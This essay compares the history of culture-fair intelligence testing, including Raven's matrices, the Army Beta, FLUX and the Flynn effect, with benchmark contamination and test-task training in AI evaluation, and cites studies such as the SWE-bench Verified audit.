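# Lessons from culture-fair testing for contamination-resistant AI evaluation

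## Prior exposure in human tests and AI evaluations

Culture-fair tests are psychological tests meant to keep language, schooling and local knowledge from affecting scores. Psychologists have been building them for about a century. Early versions were called "culture-free", which overstated what they could do. The best-known tests, by John Raven and Raymond Cattell, use abstract figures instead of words and facts. Their designers hoped to measure how well people reason without rewarding them for having already seen the material.

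Prior exposure means having encountered, before a test, anything that raises the score on it. AI evaluation has this problem too, and it is arguably worse there than in human testing. A language model learns from a huge body of text, which may include the test questions, near copies of them, or thousands of exercises of the same kind.

### What the tests consist of

An intelligence test is a set of short tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) notes that one such test has up to 15 kinds of task, including vocabulary, visual puzzles and "digit span", where the person hears a string of numbers and repeats it. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test in 1905 to pick out schoolchildren with learning difficulties. A modern IQ score shows where one person's result falls among those of other people of about the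 same age.

The AI counterpart is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change passes if it satisfies tests that the model does not see. In both fields, a single question or task is called an item.

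Test items matter mainly as evidence of the construct, which is the ability a test is supposed to measure, as distinct from the score it gives. Lumen Learning's *Foundational Concepts* points out that no single act or trait expresses intelligence, so a tester has to infer it from many small performances. The inference goes wrong if the test misses part of the construct or if the score depends on something outside it, such as having seen the answers.

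Cattell divided intelligence into fluid ability, which is reasoning about new problems, and crystallized ability, which is the use of knowledge and skills already learned. Vocabulary questions test crystallized ability, while a matrix item, a grid of figures with one missing, mostly tests fluid ability, at least the first time a person sees one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) applied the distinction to machines, separating skill at particular tasks from the ability to acquire new skills. It also introduced the puzzle test now called ARC-AGI, which assumes only basic shared knowledge.

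Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) use terms from human testing to define the damage: a contaminated item is easier for models that memorized it than for other models of equal ability. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction in *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the wider universe of similar questions. Memorizing an answer raises benchmark accuracy but does little or nothing for generalized accuracy.

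Teaching to the test is preparation aimed at a particular test, which can raise scores on that test more than the ability it is meant to measure. The Carnegie Foundation's *Teaching to the Test* describes a continuum from lessons built around the state curriculum, with no particular test in mind, to drilling pupils on the actual questions. The testing scholar James Popham thought the phrase so confusing that teachers should drop it. In his *Teaching to the Test*, he asks them to specify whether they are teaching toward a test's items or toward the curricular aim that the test represents.

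A test is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates test-takers. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, using an index of how tightly the top five models' scores cluster.

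Flawed problems can lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach on a benchmark. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which would limit a model with no prior exposure to them to a score of around 84%.

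### Exposure to the item, its type and its format

A test-taker may have already seen the item itself, other items of the same type, or only the test's format.

| Already met | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The item | A teacher drills a class on questions that will appear in the exam | A model reproduces the published fix for a SWE-bench Verified problem |
| The type or its rules | A pupil practises the kind of problem the exam sets, using different problems | Developers train a model on other maths word problems before a maths benchmark |
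| The test format | A candidate has sat multiple-choice papers before and knows not to leave blanks | A model has trained on questions with lettered options |

The SWE-bench Verified audit found unusually direct evidence of prior exposure to individual test items. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some problems. Gemini produced details of the task and the exact code change from only a problem's ID number.

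Exposure can also be less obvious. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem text does not ask for. The parameter still appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with the version of Django, a web framework, that introduced it. The model could have done this without memorizing the solution, because exposure to the code's later history was enough.

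The border between a test item and its type is blurry. *Teaching to the Test*, from the American educators' association ASCD, describes a "clone" of a test question in which only the fruit and the gender of the person eating it have changed. A pupil drilled on the clone has, for practical purposes, seen the item. As practice problems become less similar to the item, sharing its method but not its structure, the drill at some point becomes ordinary teaching, but nobody has a sharp rule for where.

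Question format can change scores a lot. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared language models trained before and after November 2023 on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of grade-school questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI), adjusting for the computation used in training. Both benchmarks are usually scored by the "cloze" method, in which the model sees only the question and its answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation. The newer models had no meaningful lead under this method. When the researchers instead listed the four options with the question and had the models pick one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag.

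The newer models were better at multiple choice, but because the questions were the same, there is little reason to think they knew more about them. Unfamiliar formats can also hide a model's ability. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that more demanding test formats lowered scores, especially for models with fewer parameters or less training.

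### A simple formula for inflated scores

Item-level exposure is the easiest kind to put into numbers. Let c be the share of a benchmark's items that a model has seen before, p its accuracy on unseen items and m its accuracy on seen ones. Then

observed score = (1 − c) × p + c × m

A model with p = 0.6 that has seen half the items and gets all of those right (c = 0.5, m = 1) scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. An uncontaminated model with p = 0.8 gets the same score, as does a model that has memorized 80% of the items and cannot answer any new ones.

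If seen and unseen items are equally hard, the inflation is c × (m − p), which is 0.2 in the example. Weaker models therefore gain more from the same leak. A model with p = 0.9 that has seen the same half of the items rises only to 0.95, so a true gap of 0.3 between the two models shrinks to 0.15. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination speeds up saturation, and this example shows one reason it could.

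Perfect recall is an extreme assumption. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every item in six benchmarks. Its average accuracy on those benchmarks was 53%, against 42% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Since the model had seen every item, c was 1 and m was 53%. Training on the benchmark items made no difference to accuracy on one of the six, a set of competition maths problems.

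Xiao and Cheng analysed older 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test sets. The models scored about 19 points higher on the original questions than on paraphrases, after adjustment for any difference in difficulty. This gap probably understates how much the contamination raised scores, because training on an original question may also help with its paraphrase.

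Given this formula, an easy correction is to drop the seen items and report p, but this recovers the uncontaminated score only if the leak is unrelated to item difficulty. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this using pairs of models trained identically, except that one of each pair also received benchmark items. The other model's score is the one the contaminated model should have had, so the corrected score can be checked against it.

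Suppose a clean model would get 0.9 on the easy half of a test and 0.3 on the hard half, for a true score of 0.6. If the hard half leaks, dropping it leaves a score of 0.9. If the easy half leaks, dropping it leaves 0.3, which is further from the true score than the contaminated score of 0.65. *The Benchmark Ceiling* predicts that easy items will leak more often, since specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less. If so, dropping leaked items would tend to make models look worse than they are.

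### When practice raises p

Training can change p, though the formula treats it as a fixed property of the model. In another arm of the experiment with the six leaked benchmarks, the same small model trained on 1.2 million examples that included no benchmark items. That version averaged 61%, compared with 53% for the version that had seen every question. In the formula, it has c = 0, so the whole improvement appears as a higher p.

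Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same thing across 56 models. At equal training computation, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Around then, developers began to describe mixing exercises and question-answer material into the main training run. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, which was not significantly different from zero. Most of the apparent gain in efficiency between the two generations therefore seems to have come from practice. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current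 ones.

Researchers disagree about whether the rise counts as ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as malpractice, and there is a good case for their view. The practised models can solve maths problems they have never seen, and nobody accuses a child of cheating for having done the exercises. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking project, is stricter. It counts a model as contaminated if it has trained on material from the same distribution as the test, even if the developers did so deliberately. The project was meant to measure what models can do from a handful of examples, which a model trained on thousands cannot show. Chollet argues more generally that with unlimited training data, developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like, and the score then reveals little about how the system would cope with a different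 task.

Much of this disagreement is about which construct the test should measure. If the construct is "solves school maths problems", practice on such problems raises the ability itself and the higher p is real. If the construct is fluid ability, practice removes the novelty that the test depended on. Chollet accepts task scores as a good measure when the task is the end goal. The problem arises when a developer trains for the task and readers take the score as a sign of general reasoning. Practice with the format is easier to judge, because hardly anyone wants to measure skill at multiple choice.

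### Where the comparison with people is weak

The vocabulary of human testing applies well enough to AI, but a person has usually seen only a small fraction of the world's published tests, while a model's training data may cover most of the public web. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) consider contamination increasingly inevitable when training sets contain trillions of words and word fragments. Borrowing tests from psychology does not avoid this problem. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested models on a published questionnaire about personal values, and GPT-4.1 matched the questions to the values they measure almost perfectly. The questionnaire is a personality-style inventory, not an intelligence test, but published intelligence test items could leak into training data in the same way.

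A model can also take a test thousands of times. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 32,000 attempts. Unlike a person, a model normally doesn't learn from this repetition, because its parameters stay fixed between runs, so the repeats only give a steadier estimate. The practice effect comes in through the developers, who see the results and choose what the next model trains on. The makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures partly by checking which ones led to the best benchmark results. Test questions can also get into later training directly, since a company may store whatever evaluators send to its model, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) warns. A bar exam has proctors and identity checks, but Wohnig and colleagues observe that AI teams can often submit as many times as they like and publish the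 results that suit them.

A good score also supports different conclusions about people and AI systems. A person who plays strong chess must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too, so their skill is some evidence of general intelligence. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may have come from its programmers or from a vast supply of games.

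Lastly, human tests compare individuals drawn from a large population. Spearman's g, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, describes variation among people. Benchmarks compare a few products, many of which have similar designs and overlapping training data. Akhtar and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they studied had recent scores for only five to seven highly capable models. When the models are so few and so closely related, a correlation between two benchmarks may reflect similar training as easily as a shared ability. Related models may also share their contamination. If every model on a leaderboard has seen about the same items, the ranking can be correct even though all the scores are too high. The results are then useful for choosing among the models, but not for deciding whether any of them can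 do the job.

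## Taking language and school knowledge out of test items

The oldest defence against prior exposure is to remove from a test whatever some people have had more chance to learn than others, and psychologists started with words. Kijamet, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)*, report that the sample used to set the 1916 American norms for Binet's test included no non-native children. Schools still gave non-native children the test, and a disproportionate number of them ended up in special education classes. A child who fails a vocabulary question in a second language may still reason well, so the score partly measures knowledge of English.

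### From the Army Beta to the Davis-Eells Games

In 1917 the psychologist Robert Yerkes and his colleagues wrote a set of intelligence tests for the US Army, which was drafting many men who could not read English. New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests* quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's description of the tests. Recruits who could read took a written test, the Army Alpha. Those who could not read, or who failed the Alpha, took a pictorial test, the Army Beta. Anyone who failed the Beta was supposed to get an individual examination.

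The Beta required no reading. In one part the men copied the symbol that went with each digit, and in another they drew the missing part of a picture. But the pictures showed American life, including a phonograph without its horn and a tennis court without its net. A recruit who had never seen a tennis court would probably miss that item, however well he reasoned. According to Understanding Race's *Yerkes Intelligence Test*, scores on the army tests tended to reflect years spent in the United States and familiarity with the dominant culture.

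Gould's argument that the Beta could not have measured intelligence at all is probably too strong. Psychologists who later gave it to college students concluded that it did measure intelligence and was well designed by the standards of its time, though it was written for a different population.

John Raven, a British psychologist, replaced pictures of things with abstract patterns. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, explain that his reasons were partly practical. In the 1930s he was studying the causes of intellectual disability, which meant testing parents and children at home, at school and at work. Some could not read, many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions, and a full Binet-type test took hours.

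Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, published in 1938, has 60 items in five sets, with items getting harder within each set and from one set to the next. Each item shows a pattern or grid with a piece missing and six or eight pieces to choose from. Raven tested learned material separately, with a vocabulary test. The matrices still used printed pages, geometric figures and a multiple-choice format, and someone had to explain the task.

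Raymond Cattell's test, introduced in 1940, also relied on figures. In its later versions for older children and adults, people continue a series of drawings, pick the odd one out, complete a matrix, or find the design that meets a given condition. Cattell first called the test "culture-free" and later "culture fair". He had removed words and pictures of familiar objects, but people still needed to be comfortable with diagrams and working quickly on paper.

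Allison Davis and Kenneth Eells took almost the opposite approach in the Davis-Eells Games of 1953. They thought the vocabulary of ordinary tests, and the tests' resemblance to school lessons, favoured middle-class American children. So they removed reading and school subjects, and used cartoons of everyday problems that they expected children of every class to recognise. A tester read the questions aloud and presented the test as a game. The test still relied on spoken English and a good deal of familiarity with American childhood. Later studies mostly found that working-class children scored about as far behind middle-class children as they did on ordinary tests.

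### Solving a matrix item

Raven's approach lasted, and it is worth seeing what is left in an item once the words and objects have gone. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, analysed the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a harder version for able adults. They found that five types of rule cover almost all of its items:

- **Constant in a row:** a feature stays the same across a row but changes from row to row.
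- **Quantitative pairwise progression:** something grows or shrinks by steps, such as one, two and then three black squares.
- **Figure addition or subtraction:** the figures in two cells combine, or one is taken away from the other, to make the third.
- **Distribution of three values:** the same three values, such as three shapes, appear once each in every row.
- **Distribution of two values:** two cells in a row share a feature and the third lacks it.

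The grid below uses the same three rules as the sample problem that Carpenter and colleagues work through. Each cell contains a shape with a line across it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Diamond, black vertical line | Square, striped vertical line | Triangle, clear vertical line |
| Row 2 | Square, clear horizontal line | Triangle, black horizontal line | Diamond, striped horizontal line |
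| Row 3 | Triangle, striped oblique line | Diamond, clear oblique line | ? |

The shapes in row 1 are a diamond, a square and a triangle, and row 2 has the same three in another order. This is a distribution of three values. Row 3 already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing cell must contain a square.

The textures follow the same type of rule. Each complete row has one black, one striped and one clear line, and row 3 lacks the black one. The lines are vertical in row 1, horizontal in row 2 and oblique in row 3, so the answer is a square with a black oblique line. Some wrong options in such an item fit only part of the solution. For example, a square with a striped line would tempt someone who had worked out the shapes and stopped there.

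People seem to solve these items one rule at a time. Carpenter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud as they worked. While solving an item with this structure, one average student looked back and forth between cells for about 23 seconds. The student mentioned the shapes first, then the lines, their shading and their direction, and then put the answer together piece by piece.

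The number of rules in an item, not counting constant ones, explained 57% of the variation in error rates across 32 items. In a separate experiment, 45 students also did the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, using a method the researchers taught them. Their errors on the puzzle and the matrix test correlated at 0.77. Both tasks require keeping track of several unfinished steps, so a matrix score seems to depend heavily on that ability as well as on spotting patterns.

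By 1990, Carpenter and colleagues had also written two computer programs that solved Raven's items. One performed like the median student in their sample and the other like one of the best. The programmers had supplied the rule types and hand-coded descriptions of the figures, so the programs never had to discover that such rules exist, which is a large part of the problem for a person new to the test.

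Removing words and facts from an item is a seriously limited defence for AI evaluation because it does not address prior exposure to the type of item. Yang and Kunda trace programs for solving Raven's matrices back to the 1960s, and developers of deep-learning systems have since been able to train on large numbers of generated puzzles in the same format.

### Pictures and materials

People, too, can get exposure through something other than words. In a study published in 1979, Robert Serpell asked children in Zambia and England to copy patterns in several materials. The English children did better with pencil and paper, and the Zambian children did better with wire, which many of them used for making toys. The two groups did about equally well with clay. If the Zambian children had simply been worse at perceiving patterns, they should have done worse with every material. Someone who had given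 them only the pencil test could easily have concluded that they were worse at it.

In *Rugby versus Soccer in South Africa*, Malda, van de Vijver and Temane (2010) cite Serpell's result and apply the same idea to reasoning and memory. They tested 501 children in grades 3 and 4: 161 Afrikaans children from a town, 181 Tswana children from a nearby township, and 159 Tswana children from a more rural area with less contact with Afrikaans culture. The researchers spent three months visiting homes and schools to learn which words, objects and customs each group knew. Then they wrote two versions of five tests, one with Afrikaans content and one with Tswana content. Each child took one version, in the child's own language.

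The picture-reasoning test works a bit like Raven's, except that the child completes a drawing of a scene. The Afrikaans version included a swimming pool, and the Tswana version showed two women making porridge in a three-legged pot. Afrikaans children averaged 26.5 points on their own version and 20.1 on the Tswana version. Rural Tswana children averaged 18.7 on their own version and 14.8 on the Afrikaans version. The township children, who knew both cultures, scored about the same on both versions.

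After adjusting for sex, grade and family wealth, Malda and colleagues found that the Afrikaans children scored 1.96 standard deviations higher than the rural Tswana children on the Afrikaans version. On the Tswana version, the rural Tswana children scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. The wealth adjustment is rough, because the Afrikaans children were so much better off that wealth and group are hard to separate. But the main result doesn't depend on it. One version being easier overall cannot explain why the Afrikaans children scored lower on the Tswana version than on the Afrikaans version while the rural Tswana children scored higher.

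Content made a clear difference on tests of short-term and working memory, but not on a test of attention. On a test of verbal reasoning, the interaction between group and version was not significant. Familiar content in the Tswana version of the picture test removed the gap between the groups, but the Tswana children never scored significantly higher than the Afrikaans children on that version.

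Raven's abstract figures don't require children to know about swimming pools or porridge, but children still differ in how much practice they have had with figures. In *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026) report results for 1,752 children aged 8 to 11 in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna who took the Coloured Progressive Matrices, a 36-item version for young children. By the existing Indian norms, 78.5% of them had a standard score of 80 or lower, where 100 is meant to be average. Taken literally, those scores would flag most of the sample as possibly having intellectual difficulties.

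Those norms came from 338 children, all at private schools, and 94.1% of their parents had at least a diploma or degree. About two-thirds of Indian pupils attend government schools. Vogelzang and colleagues therefore calculated new norms from their own sample. An 11-year-old with 16 correct answers gets a standard score below 60 on the old norms and 95 on the new ones.

New norms change whom a child is compared with, but they don't change the items or explain why the government-school children got fewer of them right. Vogelzang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the test's cultural assumptions rather than any innate difficulty with reasoning. They point out that a child needs some experience with shapes, visual puzzles and tests in general to engage with the matrices. That is plausible, but poorer schooling and home conditions could also have held back the reasoning itself. Unlike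 the South African study, this one had no second version of the test to help separate these explanations.

### The choice of items

The psychologist Robert Williams showed in 1972 how easily a test's author can decide which group scores higher. His Black Intelligence Test of Cultural Homogeneity covered the meanings of 100 words and phrases as Black Americans then used them, such as "alley apple" and "blood". He gave it to 100 Black and 100 white high school students in St. Louis. The Black students averaged 87 correct answers and the white students 51.

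The white students had not grown up with the words, so their lower scores are not evidence that they were less intelligent. Williams deliberately picked words that one group knew better, so his result does not prove that ordinary vocabulary tests are unfair in the same way. But it does show that the choice of items alone can produce a large gap in scores.

Michael Cole, a psychologist who worked among the Kpelle people of Liberia, argues in *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing* that a culture-free intelligence test is a contradiction in terms. He starts with Binet, who looked at what French schools demanded, wrote similar tasks, and kept the ones that separated older children from younger ones. Cole then imagines a West African Binet doing the same for the Kpelle.

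This Binet would leave out sowing rice, because every child can do it. He might test the names of medicinal leaves, or riddles, which Kpelle children learn. However, when Cole asked a Kpelle acquaintance whether someone could be a clever farmer, the acquaintance said no. A farmer could be hardworking or lucky, but "clever" described people who win arguments, know how to deal with strangers, or get others to help them.

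Cole describes a shaman who told a long story about his own past, then posed a riddle that supported the story's claim to special power. Listeners who accepted the riddle were partway to accepting the claim. This was clever by most standards, but a tester could hardly turn it into a test item. The shaman set the problem himself, and it worked only because of what he and his listeners already knew about each other.

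The items that look culture-free to Western psychologists are ones their own culture has made ordinary. Suppose the Kpelle test had come first, and American children's future incomes depended on it. Their parents would demand a culture-free version. The West African Binet, Cole argues, would have no reason to use geometric figures in it, because the Kpelle he describes do little drawing and have no tools for making straight lines. Nor would the West African Binet use lists of nonsense syllables. He might think a memory test based on family trees was neutral, but it would favour children who learn genealogies at home.

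### Jensen's case for testing the tests

Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist, gave the best-known defence of standard tests in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980). He remains controversial because he also argued that genes partly explain the average IQ difference between Black and white Americans. His argument about bias does not depend on that claim and deserves to be judged separately.

Jensen considers a test biased if the same score means different things for people from different groups. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a given score predicts the same school or job performance in each group. They can also compare items, because if a few questions are unfair to one group, those questions should be unusually hard for its members compared with the rest of the test. A question that looks unfair to a critic may not show this pattern.

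Jensen also objected to treating any difference in average scores as proof of bias. He called this the "egalitarian fallacy", because it assumes from the start that the groups are equal in whatever the test measures. If one of two groups of children has had almost no teaching in reading, a good reading test will show a gap between them, and a test that showed none would be useless for identifying who needs help. The same caution applies to a gap between two AI models, since contamination and real ability can produce the same benchmark score.

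Jensen is right on this point, which is a reason not to read too much into the Indian results by themselves. It is a much weaker objection to the work of Malda and colleagues, who compared two versions of the same test and showed that changing the content changed the gap. Jensen's approach requires this kind of evidence. They also tested his claim that gaps between groups grow with the mental complexity of a task because the groups differ in general ability. If that claim were true, the Afrikaans children should have kept their lead in picture reasoning on both versions, but they did not.

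Jensen's checks can also miss some kinds of bias. If an unfamiliar format makes every item harder for a group by about the same amount, no single item will stand out. And if school grades depend on the same language and habits as the test, the test may predict grades equally well for everyone even though both understate what some children can do. His favourable verdict was also limited to native-born, English-speaking Americans, so it doesn't establish whether a matrix test is fair to a child in rural South Africa.

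Cole and Jensen partly answer different questions. Cole makes a strong case that every test item must come from some culture, so no test reveals ability untouched by experience. He does not show that all tests depend on culture equally, or that a particular test is useless for a particular purpose. For example, a French school could reasonably use Binet's test to find French children who needed extra help. Jensen gives a way to investigate such uses, but a test that passed his checks would still not measure innate potential.

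Jensen treated dependence on culture as a matter of degree and wrote of "culture-reduced" tests. That name is better than either of Cattell's. Cole gives good reasons to think a "culture-free" test is impossible, and "culture fair" sounds as if the test is fair to everyone. "Culture-reduced" makes it natural to ask how much of the dependence has been removed, and for whom.

### How far the gaps narrowed

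Taking out language clearly helps people who do not know the language of the test, but it has done much less to close gaps between groups who differ in schooling and wealth. Vogelzang and colleagues list studies from Ghana, Kenya, Libya and South Africa in which scores on Raven's matrices were well below the norms. They also cite research suggesting that culture affects visual puzzles more than it affects verbal tests. Average scores on Raven's and Cattell's tests have risen more over the generations than scores on tests of learned knowledge, which suggests that experience affects performance on these puzzles too.

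The South African study allows a direct comparison because every child also completed a portion of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices. The table gives the gap between the Afrikaans and rural Tswana children on each reasoning test. These gaps are calculated from the means and standard deviations that Malda and colleagues report, without adjusting for wealth, so they differ from the adjusted figures above.

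| Test | Afrikaans lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Picture reasoning, Afrikaans content | 3.0 |
| Picture reasoning, Tswana content | 0.3 |
| Word reasoning, Afrikaans content | 1.3 |
| Word reasoning, Tswana content | 0.7 |
| Raven's matrices | 2.2 |

The gap was larger on the abstract, wordless test than on either word test, and only the pictures of Afrikaans life produced a larger one. Some of this may be due to measurement, since the word tests were less reliable and that tends to shrink a gap expressed in standard deviations. The children also took the word tests in their own languages, so language was not the obstacle it would be for an immigrant taking a test in English. Even so, it would have been a mistake to assume that abstract figures were the neutral choice for comparing these children fairly.

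### FLUX and current practice

The FLUX test, which Kijamet and colleagues developed in Luxembourg, shows how far designers now go to take language and school knowledge out of test items. Testing children in Luxembourg is difficult because they learn to read and write in German, use Luxembourgish as the everyday language of school, and start French in the first grade. About 60% of the 703 third-graders in the main sample spoke neither Luxembourgish nor German at home.

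Most of the items use simple abstract figures, following Jensen's 1980 guidelines. The bigger change is in the instructions. Many "non-verbal" tests still begin with a spoken explanation, and others use gestures, which can mean different things in different cultures. In FLUX, an animated fox demonstrates each task with body language and wordless mumbling. The fox gets one answer wrong on purpose to show the children what an error looks like. The children must then solve practice items correctly before they go on. Answers have no time limit because some cultures value precision over speed. Children respond by tapping or dragging, so they don't need to speak or write.

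The team began with 445 items and ended with 132, in 11 subtests covering reasoning with figures, reasoning with quantities, visual processing and short-term memory. Total scores correlated 0.71 with a short version of Raven's test and 0.62 with school maths results, but only 0.35 with German reading and 0.22 with German listening. This pattern is roughly what one would hope for from a test with little language in it, but Kijamet and colleagues point out that the German correlations may also be low because many of the children had only recently begun to learn the language.

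They also checked whether children of equal measured ability found some items harder depending on their home language, family background or gender. Two items showed a large effect and 24 a medium one. The effects did not consistently favour any one group, and experts found no convincing explanation for them, so the team kept the items. This is good evidence that the test does not contain a few unfair questions, but weaker evidence against a disadvantage across the whole test, for the same reason as Jensen's item checks.

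The test still requires some school knowledge. In one subtest, children work out the missing number in a series by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, which relies on all third-graders having learned to do this about equally well. The test also relies on their being comfortable with tablets and multiple-choice questions. That may be reasonable in Luxembourg, where the sample came from public schools in every district. Kijamet and colleagues want further studies elsewhere, including in non-Western countries where children may be less used to standardised tests.

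## Learning the rules of abstract puzzles

A test that requires no words or school knowledge can still reward learning, because its items share a small set of rules. Someone who knows these rules, or habitually looks for similar ones, has an advantage on every item, including items nobody has seen before.

The steps that solve the grid of diamonds, squares and triangles in the last section also solve every puzzle made by swapping in other shapes, textures and line directions. With ten of each available, a designer could choose three of each in 120 × 120 × 120 ways, or about 1.7 million, before rearranging any cells.

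### The Flynn effect

The best-known evidence that experience affects these tests comes from comparing generations. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that average IQ scores had been rising for decades, first with data from the United States and then with data from 14 countries. Publishers hide the rise when they revise a test, because they reset the average to 100. The rise shows up when the same people take an old and a new version, or when successive generations take the same version. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate as about 3 points a decade over at least the twentieth century.

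Flynn's figures for Raven's matrices were higher, at 5 to 7 points a decade. Armstrong and Woodley (2014), in *The rule-dependence model explains the commonalities between the Flynn effect and IQ*, collected gains for 14 tests, including these:

| Test | Gain per decade, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices | 5.7 |
| Jenkins Non-Verbal Test | 4.9 |
| Similarities (saying how two things are alike) | 4.0 |
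| Block Design (copying patterns with blocks) | 2.4 |
| Verbal tests | 2.0 |
| Cattell Culture Fair Test | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 |

At 5.7 points a decade, scores rise by about 28 points in 50 years. If the spread of scores stayed the same, an average person from the later generation would score higher than about 97% of the earlier one. It is hard to believe that people's capacity to reason grew that much in two generations. The common summary that scores on "culture-free" tests rose the most fits Raven's test much better than Cattell's, though the Cattell figure averages only two studies.

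Scores have also risen outside the countries Flynn studied. *A Cross-Temporal Meta-Analysis of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Wongupparaj, Kumari and Morris, 2015) related each published sample's average score to its year of publication. The data, which the team released with *IQ score gains over 65 years worldwide* (2019), cover 744 samples and 202,468 people between 1950 and 2014. Robin Morris said in a statement from King's College London that the study confirmed the Flynn effect "beyond reasonable doubt" and that low-income countries were catching up. An earlier meta-analysis of 798 samples from 45 countries found that scores on Raven's matrices also depended on how much schooling the participants had and how widespread education was in their country.

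In some rich countries the rise has since slowed or reversed. Denmark has unusually good data because nearly all young men take the same intelligence test before military service. Its questions have not changed since 1957 and none is multiple-choice, so better guessing cannot explain much of the trend. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of men born from 1940 to 2000, on a scale where men born in 1940 averaged 100. Average scores rose by an estimated 3.8 points over the 1940s birth years but only 0.3 points over those of the 1970s. They peaked at 108.9 for men born in 1980 and then began to fall. The peak is estimated from a fitted curve because complete scores are missing for men born between 1959 and 1986.

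Part of the fall in Danish scores may be due to a change in the test's format rather than a decline in reasoning. Scores dropped by a full point between men born in 1991 and men born in 1992, just as the draft boards moved the same questions from a paper booklet to a computer. But the boards have also been excusing more men from the test, and those men would probably have scored below average, so the true fall could be larger than the recorded one.

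*Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared US results from 186 people who took both the 2008 and 2024 versions of the main adult IQ test. The gain was 1.2 points a decade, well below the expected 3. A second comparison, with 98 sixteen-year-olds, gave the same figure. These samples are small, and the result may not apply to younger children.

We would expect a slowdown if much of the rise came from a skill that almost everyone eventually picks up. We would also expect one if improvements in health and schooling had levelled off, so we cannot determine the cause from the shape of the curve alone.

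### Fox and Mitchum's theory

*A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests* (Fox and Mitchum, 2013) proposes that people born later do better on Raven's matrices because they are better at matching parts of a puzzle that do not look alike.

Two puzzles made of letters, similar to ones they use, show the difference. In "PQ is to RS as PQ is to R_", the missing letter is S, which can be found by copying. In "PQR is to RPQ as SPS is to QQ_", copying fails, and so does the next obvious idea, moving the last letter to the front. The answer is P, because every letter appears exactly twice on each side of "as".

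The rule, "everything comes in pairs", is familiar, but the puzzle is hard because a solver has no obvious reason to read the letter P as "half of a pair". The solver has to give up the first reading of the puzzle and try others. The hardest items in Raven's test use the same rule, which Carpenter and colleagues call a distribution of two values. Learning to keep looking after the obvious reading fails helps with any item of this kind.

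The theory predicts which items should show the largest gains across generations. Fox and Mitchum graded the rules in all 36 items of the Advanced Progressive Matrices by how alike the matching parts are. At level 1, the parts look the same and sit in the same place in their rows or columns. At level 2, they share either appearance or place, and at level 3 they share neither. If later generations are better at matching unlike parts, their gains should be concentrated on items with higher-level rules. Items with more rules should be harder for everyone, but the number of rules should not predict which items became easier over time.

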